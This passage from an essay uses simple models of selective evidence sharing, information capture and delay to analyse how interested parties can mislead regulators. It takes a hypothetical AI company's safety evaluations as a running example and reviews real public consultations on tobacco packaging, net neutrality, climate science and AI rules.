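If B works 55% of the time, each success adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the log odds, and each failure subtracts the same amount, which we can call one point. Six successes in ten trials therefore add two points and raise a credence of 25% to about 33%, while four successes subtract two points and lower it to about 18%.

A study of ten trials averages 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so its expected score is +1 point. But about 26% of honest studies will have four successes or fewer and favour the wrong side. Studies with four successes occur 16.0% of the time and score −2 points, those with three occur 7.5% of the time and score −4, and those with two occur 2.3% of the time and score −6. Including the rarer studies with one success or none, adverse results contribute −0.79 points per study, averaged over all studies run.

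Suppose 20 scientists test B in each round. On average, the propagandist finds about five adverse studies and forwards 20 × 0.79 = 15.8 points of evidence against B. A policy maker who hears directly from *m* scientists gets *m* points in favour, so the policy maker's belief moves towards the truth, on average, only if *m* is at least 16. With 15 scientists, it moves away from the truth by an average of 0.8 points a round.

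A policy maker who hears ten of the 20 and starts at 25% will be at about 9% after one average round and 1% after three. Without the propagandist, the same policy maker would be at 71% after one round and 99% after three.

| Scientists | Success rate of B | Trials per study | Adverse studies | Points from each scientist heard | Points from the propagandist | Scientists a policy maker must hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
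| 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 26% | +1 | −15.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 100 | 13% | +10 | −16.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 100 | 13% | +10 | −1.6 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 10 | 5% | +4 | −2.4 | 1 |

(A point is worth more in the last row, because each trial says more when the options differ more, but this doesn't affect the comparison within the row.)

Larger studies reduce the propagandist's influence. With 100 trials per study, adverse results are half as common but each is more convincing, so the propagandist has about as much material as before, while each honest study counts for ten times as much. In the simulations too, a propagandist had almost no effect once studies were large enough. A larger difference between A and B also protected policy makers, because it left fewer adverse results to forward.

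In the simulations, it always helped when policy makers heard from more scientists, but increasing the number of scientists in the field often didn't help. By the same arithmetic, if a policy maker has time to hear from only ten scientists, belief moves towards the truth when there are 12 in the field and away from it when there are 13, because the extra scientist gives the propagandist more evidence to choose from while the policy maker still hears from only ten.

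The effect of propaganda also depends on how quickly scientists agree. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier found that scientists often do better when they agree slowly, because a run of bad luck is then less likely to make all of them abandon the better option. Weatherall and colleagues found that slow agreement can hurt policy makers when the propagandist is winning, because each extra round of debate supplies more adverse results. When B worked 55% of the time and studies had five trials, policy makers did better if the scientists agreed quickly. When B worked 70% of the time and studies had 20 trials, the scientists were winning, and a slower debate gave policy makers time to learn that B was better.

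### Many small evaluations or a few large ones

The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose existing coding assistants complete a standard mock attack half the time, and a regulator wants to know whether Heron is more dangerous, at 55%, or less dangerous, at 45%. Heron's true rate is 55%. Twenty laboratories each run ten attacks with Heron, and about five find that it succeeded less than half the time. Larkfield posts only those five reports in the regulator's forum, with links to the data.

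A regulator who reads 15 of the 20 laboratories' reports, along with everything Larkfield posts, will on average become more confident that Heron is the safer product. If two laboratories had instead run the 200 attacks, 100 each, reading one of their reports would be enough to move the regulator toward the correct conclusion. If Heron were the safer product, Larkfield's rival could use the same method to make Heron look dangerous.

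Outside evaluators often have only a few days with an AI system, which pushes them towards small tests. But a few large tests have their own weakness, which the theoretical model leaves out because it assumes that every trial measures the right thing. If the mock hospital is unrealistic, all 100 attacks on it share that flaw, which 20 laboratories with different designs might notice.

Weatherall and colleagues suggest that scientists could combine small studies before publishing them, which would keep the variety. If the 20 laboratories published one joint result from their 200 attacks, that result would point the wrong way only about 7% of the time. Larkfield could still quote a single laboratory's figures from the joint report, but anyone who looked them up would also find the total.

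### Unpublished failures and equal time

A propagandist with money can also run new studies, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. In their second set of simulations, the propagandist runs the same honest experiments as everyone else but publishes only those that favour A. The propagandist's best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. If B succeeds 55% of the time and the propagandist can run 1,000 trials, a single study using all of them has less than a one in a thousand chance of favouring A. Splitting them into 1,000 one-trial studies would produce about 450 failures, and publishing only those could make it look as though B never works.

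More independent scientists always help against biased production, because the propagandist doesn't use their results. Selective sharing is often more effective when the field is large and the question is hard. It is also cheaper, and readers can't dismiss the results as industry research.

Weatherall and colleagues also give an example of the strategy Bak-Coleman and colleagues described, in which industry funds scientists whose methods already suit it. Industry funded studies that measured a class of heart drugs' effect on irregular heartbeats as a proxy for deaths from heart failure. The drugs looked successful in these studies, but later research that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. Many AI benchmarks are similar proxies, so a developer could do the same by funding the ones on which its model looks safest.

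People can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for B and one for A in each round. American broadcasters worked under a rule like this from 1949 to 1987. The policy makers, who now heard only from the journalist, still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

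With ten trials per study, an average favourable result adds about 3.5 points and an average adverse one subtracts about 3, so a balanced pair adds only half a point. On average, two results chosen at random add 2 points, and all 20 add 20. A forum that gives each side one speaker on a factual question makes the same mistake as the journalist.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The policy makers in the model are easier to mislead than they need to be, partly because they count some evidence twice, once when a scientist reports it and again when the propagandist forwards it. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because repetition does make evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. In the worked example, the number of scientists a policy maker must hear falls from 16 to 9 without double counting.

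The propagandist also has a steady supply of material, because scientists keep producing new adverse results. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) instead gave 30 simulated scientists a fixed pool of nine pieces of evidence to discover. A quarter of the scientists served industry and shared only the misleading pieces. This roughly doubled the group's average error during much of the first half of the simulation, because those pieces spread before anyone had found the rest. The other scientists eventually found the missing evidence, and the group moved towards the right answer. This recovery is reassuring for questions that stay open for decades, but Larkfield may have replaced Heron by the time the evidence is complete.

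A more important assumption is that policy makers trust the propagandist as much as they trust any scientist. Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), studied what happens when people can learn whom to trust. Their biased agent is a drug company that promotes its product regardless of the evidence and reports success rates that are slightly too high. In one example, the company's drug works 50% of the time and the alternative works 51%.

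When doctors in the model had to give every source equal weight, they never permanently settled on the better drug. Once they all prescribed it, only the company was still testing the other one, and some doctors gradually switched back because of its figures. They then saw how their own patients did and returned to the better drug, and the cycle began again. Six doctors used the better drug 42% of the time when they had few connections, and 63% of the time when they all shared results with one another. *Public and private beliefs under disinformation in social networks* (2023) reports a similar result from a different model, in which one conspirator among 100 agents prevented full agreement on the truth.

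Holman and Bruner then let doctors give less weight to any source whose results looked statistically surprising. In a case with a larger bias, use of the better drug rose from almost zero to 80%. The rule worked best against gross exaggeration, and a company that exaggerated only a little could keep its influence. Some doctors also kept listening to the company because it had helped form their beliefs, so its results didn't surprise them.

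Holman and Bruner compare this to the history of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, but doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s. Holman and Bruner blame drug companies' marketing, mainly because they can't find another explanation for such wide use. This is plausible, but it depends on whether they considered all the likely alternatives.

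Someone who shares selectively may be easier to catch than someone who exaggerates a little. Suppose Larkfield has forwarded ten of the small studies and every one makes Heron look safe. Even if Heron were the safer product, only about half of such studies would make it look safe, so ten in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The regulator can infer that Larkfield is choosing which studies to forward.

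The regulator can learn even more if it knows that 20 laboratories ran tests and that Larkfield forwards every result that helps its case. If only five reports arrive, the other 15 didn't help Larkfield. Five helpful results out of 20 are about 15 times as likely if Heron is the more dangerous product, which is enough to raise a credence of 25% that it is to about 83%. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) argues that a sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want may not need competing advocates. In this case, the regulator would need a count of the studies, which a public register could provide.

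People can also discount the wrong sources. In *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025) simulated 20 scientists and 20 citizens, with no propagandist and every result sent to every citizen. Citizens who took the results at face value usually reached the right answer, even when the tests were fairly inaccurate. But when scientists and citizens trusted people less the more those people's beliefs differed from their own, at best slightly more than half of the citizens reached it. A forum should therefore judge contributors by whether their results hold up, since judging them by whether they agree with the regulator could do as much damage as a propagandist.

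The last assumption is that nobody argues for B. Suppose an opponent forwards every result from the 20 scientists that favours B. Those results are worth 35.8 points a round and the propagandist's are worth 15.8, so a policy maker who hears only these two advocates gains a net 20 points, the same as if they had read all 20 studies. Two completely one-sided advocates can supply the whole record between them, as long as nobody limits them to the same number of results.

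This works only if their interests are opposed enough. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally bring out all the information when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica explain their result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, someone wants it known. Larkfield and its rival are willing to expose each other's flaws, but neither gains from revealing a flaw that all coding assistants share. The hospital would want to know about such a flaw but may not have the means to find it.

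### When the other side can't afford to answer

In the example, if the policy maker hears from no scientists directly, the advocate for B must forward at least 45% of the favourable results to outweigh the propagandist. The advocate therefore has to find these results, understand them and submit them on time in each round.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that the work of reading submissions can decide the outcome. Information capture means gaining influence over a regulator through the volume and complexity of the information submitted. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit their length. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages in a brief, which forces lawyers to choose their best arguments. People who submit comments in a consultation have little reason to keep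 them short, and the agency and everyone else must do the work of reading them.

As the filings grow longer and more technical, groups with little money drop out because they can't afford the experts and struggle to persuade donors to fund a dispute over details. That leaves the agency with one well-informed side, which can also threaten to sue. Unlike older kinds of regulatory capture, this doesn't depend on officials who want favours or future jobs. It can even happen unintentionally, because a company that answers every question thoroughly also makes the filings longer.

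Wagner and two colleagues studied US Environmental Protection Agency rules on hazardous air pollutants. Industry took part in every case and sent more than 76% of the comments. Public interest representatives, a category that included state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half and sent about 5%. On average, the agency made more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. Information capture would produce this pattern, but industry may also have found more real mistakes because it knows its own factories. Wagner acknowledges that the importance of the changes is still unclear.

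Larkfield could do something similar with Heron by submitting 4,000 pages of test logs. A hospital association with one analyst who reads 100 pages a day would need 40 working days to read them. The analyst can use AI models to summarise the logs, but Larkfield can also use such models to write more.

A government can pay for some of the missing scrutiny itself. *Manufacturing doubt* (2018) models a populist government, which does what citizens believe is good for them, and an industry that misleads those citizens about its products. In the model, the government may support research because the findings let companies falsely reassure people, and an independent research agency helps limit the damage.

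### Why delay can be enough

A party that benefits from the status quo can gain just by delaying a decision. Suppose Heron is already on sale, and the regulator will restrict it once it is 95% sure that Heron is more dangerous than existing assistants. The regulator starts at 25%, hears from 18 of the 20 laboratories each month, and needs about 20 points of evidence to reach 95%. Without Larkfield's selected reports, it gains 18 points a month and reaches 95% in the second month. With them, it gains 2.2 points a month and reaches 95% in the tenth.

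The regulator reaches the right answer either way, but Larkfield has gained eight months. If Heron earns Larkfield $3 million a month, the delay is worth $24 million, while forwarding other people's studies costs almost nothing.

Real companies can make the same calculation. Wagner cites a 1991 estimate by the legal scholars Sidney Shapiro and Thomas McGarity about American workplace safety rules. Court challenges delayed these rules by two years on average. At 8% interest, a trade association could save its industry $320,000 by appealing, which is roughly two years' interest on $2 million. It could pay its lawyers up to $640 an hour and still come out ahead, even if it lost the appeal.

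Wagner also quotes advice from the 1970s by the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam for companies facing regulation. If delay is useful, a company can give the agency more information than the agency can absorb. If it has to hand over a damaging document, it can hide the document among irrelevant ones, or dispute its reliability and start a new study. If the proceedings last long enough, the company can ask for another hearing on the grounds that better information may have become available.

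Once Heron is on sale, delay also weakens the hospital's position, because the risk continues while the parties argue. Environmental groups face the same problem when considering a court challenge to a weak pollution rule, since the old pollution continues while the case is heard. The hospital may accept a weak restriction now rather than hold out for a better one next year, and Larkfield can bargain with that in mind.

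## What public consultations on other technologies show

Larkfield's eight-month delay came from a made-up calculation, but records of real consultations show what participation has achieved and how interested parties have used it. Most research on these consultations covers environmental decisions in the United States, where agencies have faced pressure to involve the public since the 1970s.

### What researchers measured

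In 2008 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed this research. According to the news report *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), the panel concluded that participation, when agencies do it correctly, improves their decisions and makes the people affected more likely to see them as legitimate.

*The Effects of Public Participation*, the National Academies panel's chapter on results, judges forums by three outcomes: the quality of the assessment or decision, its legitimacy (whether people accepted it), and capacity (whether they learned enough to take part more effectively). Ending a factual dispute is not one of them, so a forum could do well on all three while its members still disagreed about whether a chemical causes cancer.

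In one experiment, Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator in space. He told some of them that the decision rested on expert knowledge, and the others that it rested equally on expert knowledge and public participation. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly and nobody in either group had taken part in the decision. This supports the claim that people accept decisions in which the public had a say, but it also means that an agency could win some acceptance just by announcing that it had consulted the public.

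People can also rate a forum highly without cooperating more afterwards. Researchers compared 20 estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust, fairness and agreement, but scored lower on a measure of actual cooperation. The panel suggested that the programme may have attracted the harder cases, that attitudes may be easier to change than behaviour, or that the progress was only symbolic.

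Much of the research relies on participants' own accounts, and people who enjoyed the process tend to rate everything about it highly. The panel also warned that people who favour participation are more likely to study it. It still thought the benefits were real, because different methods gave similar results. But it found that some forums had left matters worse than a less open process would have.

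### The 239 cases

The largest study that the panel used comes from two researchers at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, screened more than 1,800 published case studies and kept 239, ranging from public hearings on hunting to formal negotiations over hazardous waste. They and a colleague read each one and scored it on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high.

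They judged success by five goals. The figures are percentages of the cases with good enough data, which numbered between 86 and 195 depending on the goal.

| Goal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 9% | 15% | 77% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| Resolving conflict among competing interests | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 15% | 27% | 58% |
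| Building trust in the agency | 41% | 14% | 45% |

The quality score is the best support here for the idea that outsiders know things experts don't, because it covers finding mistakes, supplying information and suggesting better options. The conflict score is the closest measure of whether participation settles disputes, but it doesn't show whether a dispute was resolved.

Intensive forums did much better than open ones. According to the National Academies, more than 90% of the negotiations and mediations in this collection rated as highly successful, against fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings. But the ratings reflect only the people who took part, and in 58% of the cases with data, the organisers had left out somebody with an interest in the decision. Among 73 consensus-seeking forums that resolved a conflict, 36% did so partly because a group was excluded, dissenters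 walked out, or the members put off an issue they couldn't agree on. That figure is a minimum, because many case studies didn't give enough information to tell.

The state conservation agency selected eleven people for a task force on deer near Rochester, New York. They reached consensus on how to control the deer population, with little input from anyone else. Protesters then came to the press conference, opponents got a court injunction that delayed the plan, and two households that supported it received fake pipe bombs.

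The scores also depend on what the original case studies reported, and the consistency standard required two people scoring the same case to agree only two-thirds of the time. Beierle and Cayford found some bias towards successful cases, though not enough to change their main conclusions. Only about 16% of the cases concerned national policy, so the collection is better evidence about a local clean-up than about a decision like Heron's release, which would affect people everywhere.

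### When the dispute was about facts

Some forums did take on factual questions directly. *Context*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, describes a power plant in Virginia whose cooling water was hotter than its permit allowed. Everyone accepted the temperature readings, but nobody knew whether the warm water harmed life in the lake. Scientists representing the company, the government agencies and parts of the public designed a study together and picked a research team they all accepted. Practitioners call this joint fact-finding. It makes the result harder to dismiss, because each side agrees to the method before knowing whom the answer will help.

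In another case, a dispute over whether nitrogen or phosphorus was causing excess algae in a bay had held up federal clean-water money. Each side cited its own studies. The organisers brought together the scientists who had written those studies, and the scientists reported that they agreed on a great deal and listed the questions that remained. A forum on Heron could do the same with Larkfield's engineers and the two testers before inviting anyone else to interpret their results.

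More research doesn't help resolve a dispute if it addresses the wrong question. In the early 1990s, California proposed spraying the insecticide malathion to wipe out Mediterranean fruit flies, which threatened a $2 billion fruit and vegetable industry. Much of the official work estimated malathion's danger to people. Some critics argued that the flies were already established across the state, so targeted spraying would fail however safe it was. Uncertainty about the flies mattered more to the dispute than uncertainty about people's health, but the risk assessment covered only health.

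The panel found no support for the view that difficult or incomplete science rules out useful participation. Dietz, who had co-edited the panel's review, recommends in *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication* (2013) going back and forth between scientific analysis and public discussion, since every decision involves both facts and values. These examples make that advice plausible, but the panel called the evidence for particular techniques weak and declined to recommend any of them as best practice.

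### Negotiated rules and lawsuits

If participation settles disputes, it should lead to fewer lawsuits. Negotiated rulemaking, which American agencies have used for some of their rules, offers a test. An agency forms a committee of companies, campaign groups and its own staff, who try to agree on a draft rule before it goes out for public comment. Supporters promised that this would save time and keep rules out of court.

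Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that federal agencies had completed 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of all the rules they issued. The twelve from the Environmental Protection Agency took an average of 1,013 days. An earlier study had found an average of 1,108 days for the agency's more substantial rules, so negotiation seemed to save about three months.

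Even that saving is doubtful, because Coglianese counted from the day the agency announced the negotiation, while the earlier study counted from the day the rule entered the agency's internal system. For four negotiated rules that appear in both studies, Coglianese's method gives 647 days and the earlier one gives 778, which is 131 days more. If the same difference applied to all twelve negotiated rules, they would have averaged 1,144 days, slightly longer than ordinary rules. Negotiation also took more of everyone's working time while it lasted.

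The record on lawsuits was worse. Coglianese reported that six of the twelve negotiated rules ended up in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. A later comparison by the political scientist Laura Langbein, which the 2008 panel reviewed, covered eight negotiated rules and six ordinary ones. The 152 participants she surveyed thought negotiation had settled more issues and produced better rules, but there was no difference in how often people sued.

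Twelve rules is a small number, and the agency chose which ones to negotiate, so it may have picked unusual cases. Philip Harter, a leading advocate of the procedure, disputed the findings, and Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter's criticisms lacked support. As Coglianese acknowledged, a lawsuit isn't always a sign of failure, because companies and agencies that get on well still sue each other. But the results are hard to reconcile with the promise that a fair negotiation keeps a dispute from reopening.

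The lawsuits often came from people who had not taken part in the negotiations. In 1991 environmental groups and the owners of a coal plant near the Grand Canyon agreed to cut the plant's sulphur emissions by 90%. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant then sued because they expected to pay more for it. They lost, but the case took a year and a half.

Groups that help negotiate a rule may still challenge it in court, as happened with a rule on cleaner petrol. Car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmentalists negotiated the rule, and a report called the result nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule, the oil industry's main association and Texaco had both challenged a provision on publishing refiners' data. A trade association of fuel hauliers, which was not on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable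 for the fuel they carried. Drivers, whom nobody had consulted, complained of higher prices and of headaches that they blamed on an additive called MTBE. The negotiators' agreement couldn't settle what effects MTBE would have, and the press later reported that it was getting into groundwater.

### Tobacco companies and plain packets

In these American cases, most participants seem to have wanted a decision, though not always the same one. In 2012, the British government asked whether to require standardised cigarette packaging, which replaces a brand's colours and logo with a drab design and large health warnings. Cigarette makers, by contrast, wanted to prevent a decision, and the country's four largest replied that the evidence didn't show the packaging would work.

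*A Critical Evaluation of the Volume, Relevance and Quality of Evidence* (Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) examined 143 pieces of evidence the companies had cited. The companies used 77 of them to argue that the measure would fail, but only 17 of the 77 were about standardised packaging. Fourteen of those 17 had links to the tobacco industry, and none had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Studies in a systematic review of the subject were significantly more likely than these 17 to be independent and peer-reviewed.

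A count like this can't show whether any of the 17 was sound. Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014) therefore examined how the companies used evidence, in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*. They found that the companies repeatedly misquoted studies in ways that changed their main message. The companies also imitated scientific criticism by faulting each study for not being perfect, as a lawyer might attack a witness, without asking what the studies showed together. They promoted a large body of research on other influences on smoking and left out relevant research of their own. All the researchers were critics of the industry, but readers can check the misquotations against the original studies.

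Under Boaz Miller's test, a threshold for evidence must not make an unwelcome result nearly impossible. The demand for perfect studies fails this test because no study could have measured the effect of standardised cigarette packets on British smoking rates before Britain had them.

In July 2013 the government delayed its decision, saying it would wait for more evidence, particularly from Australia, which had introduced the packets the previous December. This was close to what the companies had asked for, though ministers had other political reasons to hesitate, and the two papers can't show which reason mattered most. That November the government asked Cyril Chantler, a paediatrician, to report by the spring on whether the measure was likely to improve public health, especially children's. He concluded that it probably would. Parliament approved the rules in March 2015, and they took effect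 in May 2016, just after the companies lost a High Court challenge to them.

### Millions of invented commenters

People can also corrupt a consultation without making any argument about evidence. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Anyone could comment online, and the commission received more than 22 million comments. In *Fake Comments* (2021), the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

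More than 8.5 million fake comments came from a campaign that large broadband companies had funded to show public support for repeal. Marketing firms were supposed to find real people who agreed, but several made up people's consent or copied names from old lists. The investigators didn't find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though they thought the companies had ignored warning signs. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported keeping the rules. A 19-year-old college student sent 7.7 million of those using automated software and invented names.

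The commission repealed the rules that December, much as it had proposed, so the fake comments neither delayed the decision nor visibly changed it. It had said that it would consider the substance of comments, not their number. That policy kept it from counting invented people, but it also meant that millions of real people were mistaken in thinking their comments were votes. The fraud created a false picture of public opinion more than it created doubt about a fact. Larkfield's rival would gain little from sending a million identical objections to Heron if the regulator had to answer each distinct argument only once.

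### Opening up climate science

Some scholars thought that exposing scientific uncertainty would make politics more democratic. The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that people would stop deferring to experts once they saw them disagree about new environmental risks. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that an "extended peer community" that includes laypeople should judge the quality of science when the stakes are high and the facts uncertain.

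Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, found that fossil fuel companies and wealthy conservative foundations were better placed than ordinary citizens to use the openness of U.S. federal agencies. The agencies had worked under standard rules of openness since 1946, and later laws required them to give notice and allow participation. The companies and foundations drew on about ten scientists who doubted that people were dangerously warming the planet, and spent heavily to put those scientists' views before the public and Congress.

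In 1991, as Congress was considering energy taxes, a group of electric utilities, coal companies and manufacturers ran advertisements under the name Information Council for the Environment. One falsely claimed that Minneapolis had grown colder, which would have been weak evidence against global warming even if true. The group's internal plan was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)" and to target less educated people because they had responded best in tests. The plan doesn't show what the organisers privately believed.

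In 1998 tens of thousands of American scientists received a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut greenhouse gases. It came with an article laid out to look like one from the journal of the National Academy of Sciences, which had not published it. More than 15,000 people signed, few of them climate experts, and a senator told Congress that nearly all of them had suitable training. Critics added fake signatures, including one for "Dr." Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls, to show that nobody was checking. The organiser first declined to say who had paid for the campaign, then acknowledged that it was mainly industry groups.

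These campaigns presented the sceptics as brave outsiders and the scientific mainstream as just another interest group. They benefited from the language of openness, because an invitation to hear every voice gives a dozen scientists the same standing as several thousand. When a congressman was asked at a 1995 hearing for peer-reviewed support for his doubts about ozone depletion, he answered that he had consulted one sceptical scientist and would stand with him.

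Lahsen's complaint is about money, concealment and the attention that unreviewed claims received. She doesn't claim that the sceptics were necessarily wrong or that dissent is useless. Environmental groups also chose the evidence that suited them, and critics can correct biases in the mainstream. She suggests giving more weight to peer-reviewed work and asking who paid for a claim, while admitting that peer review makes mistakes. Favouring peer-reviewed work would be hard in the Heron case, because neither Larkfield's safety case nor the testers' report would have gone through a journal.

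It is also hard to say how much the campaigns delayed climate policy. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, but it had economic and diplomatic reasons as well, and polls still found most Americans worried about warming. Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, thinks it is too simple to blame poorly informed voters and oil money. The UN's climate panel had run one of the most open and inclusive scientific assessments, but agreement among scientists doesn't amount to public assent. People also have to trust the institutions that speak for the science, and countries differ in what earns that trust.

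### Five authors at the Energy Department

In 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five people to review climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All were well known for disputing mainstream conclusions, and McKitrick had criticized the hockey-stick graph. They worked in private and published their report in July. On the same day, the EPA cited it in a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions of these gases from cars.

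The Energy Department allowed about a month for public comments. In that time, more than 85 scientists, organised by the climate researchers Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They went through the report chapter by chapter and argued that it misrepresented studies and left out conflicting evidence. In September the National Academies published their own review, concluding that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

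Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires official advisory groups to be balanced and to meet in public. The act is one of the openness laws that Lahsen described. Wright disbanded the advisory group in September, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law.

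The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026 anyway. It based the repeal mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act and said it wasn't relying on the five-author report. Opponents challenged the repeal in court. The criticism may have persuaded the agency that the report was too weak to defend before a judge. But although scientists won most of the argument about evidence, they couldn't prevent the repeal, because officials could justify it on other grounds.

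### The question, the evidence and the end date

These forums differed in who set the question. The 2008 panel called the power to define the questions "critical" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2008). Wright had that power and also picked everyone who would answer. The tobacco companies lacked that power, but they still changed the question from whether plain packets would probably help to whether any single study had proved it.

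Letting participants help choose the question can make it possible to settle a dispute. When a company wanted to mine near a wildlife refuge in the American Southeast, some people would discuss only whether to mine, and others only how to do it safely. According to the National Academies, the organisers ran both discussions at once, without asking anyone to accept the mine in advance. The discussion about whether to mine ended in an agreement not to open it. For Heron, this approach would mean letting the hospital and the testers help write the question before Larkfield narrows it to whether 300 attacks failed.

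The forums also differed in who could see the evidence. In Virginia, all sides chose the researchers and would see the same results. The tobacco companies kept relevant research to themselves, so readers of their submissions couldn't tell what was missing. The studies cited in the Energy Department's report and most of the climate data were public, so 85 scientists could check them within a month. Critics of an AI company usually lack that access. If the report had relied on Larkfield's private logs, the scientists could have complained about its five authors but not shown where it was wrong.

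An end date matters most when one side benefits from waiting. The packaging consultation had a closing date for comments but none for the decision, so the government could ask for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. The dispute progressed again once Chantler had a narrow question and a date to answer it by. Deadlines don't make an answer right, though. The net-neutrality and climate forums both closed on time, and the comments had little visible effect in either on what officials had already proposed.

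These cases are too few and too different to show which of the three features matters most. Researchers and journalists also tend to write about forums that went unusually well or badly. But the failures suggest that adding participants does little to help when one party controls the question or hides the evidence, or when nobody has to make a decision.

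## Public consultations on AI rules

Governments now consult the public about AI too. Most of these consultations concern general rules or national plans, rather than whether a system like Heron is safe enough to release. They still show what companies, campaigners and researchers submit when governments are writing AI rules, and what officials do with those submissions.

### What commenters sent to American agencies

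In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence that commenters gave US federal agencies in 40 dockets on AI. Dockets are the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information, and all 40 had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. From 13,698 comments, the researchers removed those shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns, and files without readable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to identify the citations in each remaining comment.

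Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. The table compares the other groups' citations with those in a business comment of the same length.

| Who commented | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
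| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

(Chance could explain the 1.1, the 1.2 and the 2.8.)

In the researchers' statistical model, a comment of typical length had about four citations if it came from a business, about nine if it came from civil society, and nearly ten if it came from a university. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited law more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

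Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. After allowing for differences between organisations, the researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they relied on preprints. Of these preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Giving more weight to peer-reviewed work, as Lahsen suggests, would therefore mean discounting about two-fifths of the research that commenters cite on AI.

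Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of health consultations. They found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations, an average of about 55 each. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

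### What a count of citations leaves out

Tran and colleagues conclude that these results give little support to the idea that companies achieve information capture (influence through the volume and complexity of what they submit) with comments alone. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical references, their comments should contain more references than other people's, but they contain fewer. The researchers think the few organisations that keep citing themselves pose more of a risk.

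This is useful evidence, but holding length constant removes from the comparison much of the volume that worried Wagner. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would have roughly as many citations. The researchers also excluded appended reports, which is probably where Larkfield would put its 4,000 pages of test logs. The exclusion may not matter much, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. A bigger difference from Wagner's pollution rules is that many of the AI dockets have not led to a binding rule, so companies had less to gain by overwhelming the agency.

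The number of citations also doesn't show whether a source is accurate or whether the commenter described it fairly. Britain's cigarette makers, for example, would have scored well on a citation count. For the same reason, citation counts are weak evidence for Tran and colleagues' description of civil society organisations as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen a decision maker's options. A campaign group could cite fifty varied sources that all favour a ban. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment supports.

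About three-quarters of the original comments dropped out because they were under two pages, and individuals wrote most of those. Some of the duplicate comments came from people who work in animation and objected that AI companies had trained systems on their work without consent or payment. Such comments add nothing to a count of sources, but an agency can learn from them who expects to lose their livelihood. Dockets also leave out what companies tell officials in private. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

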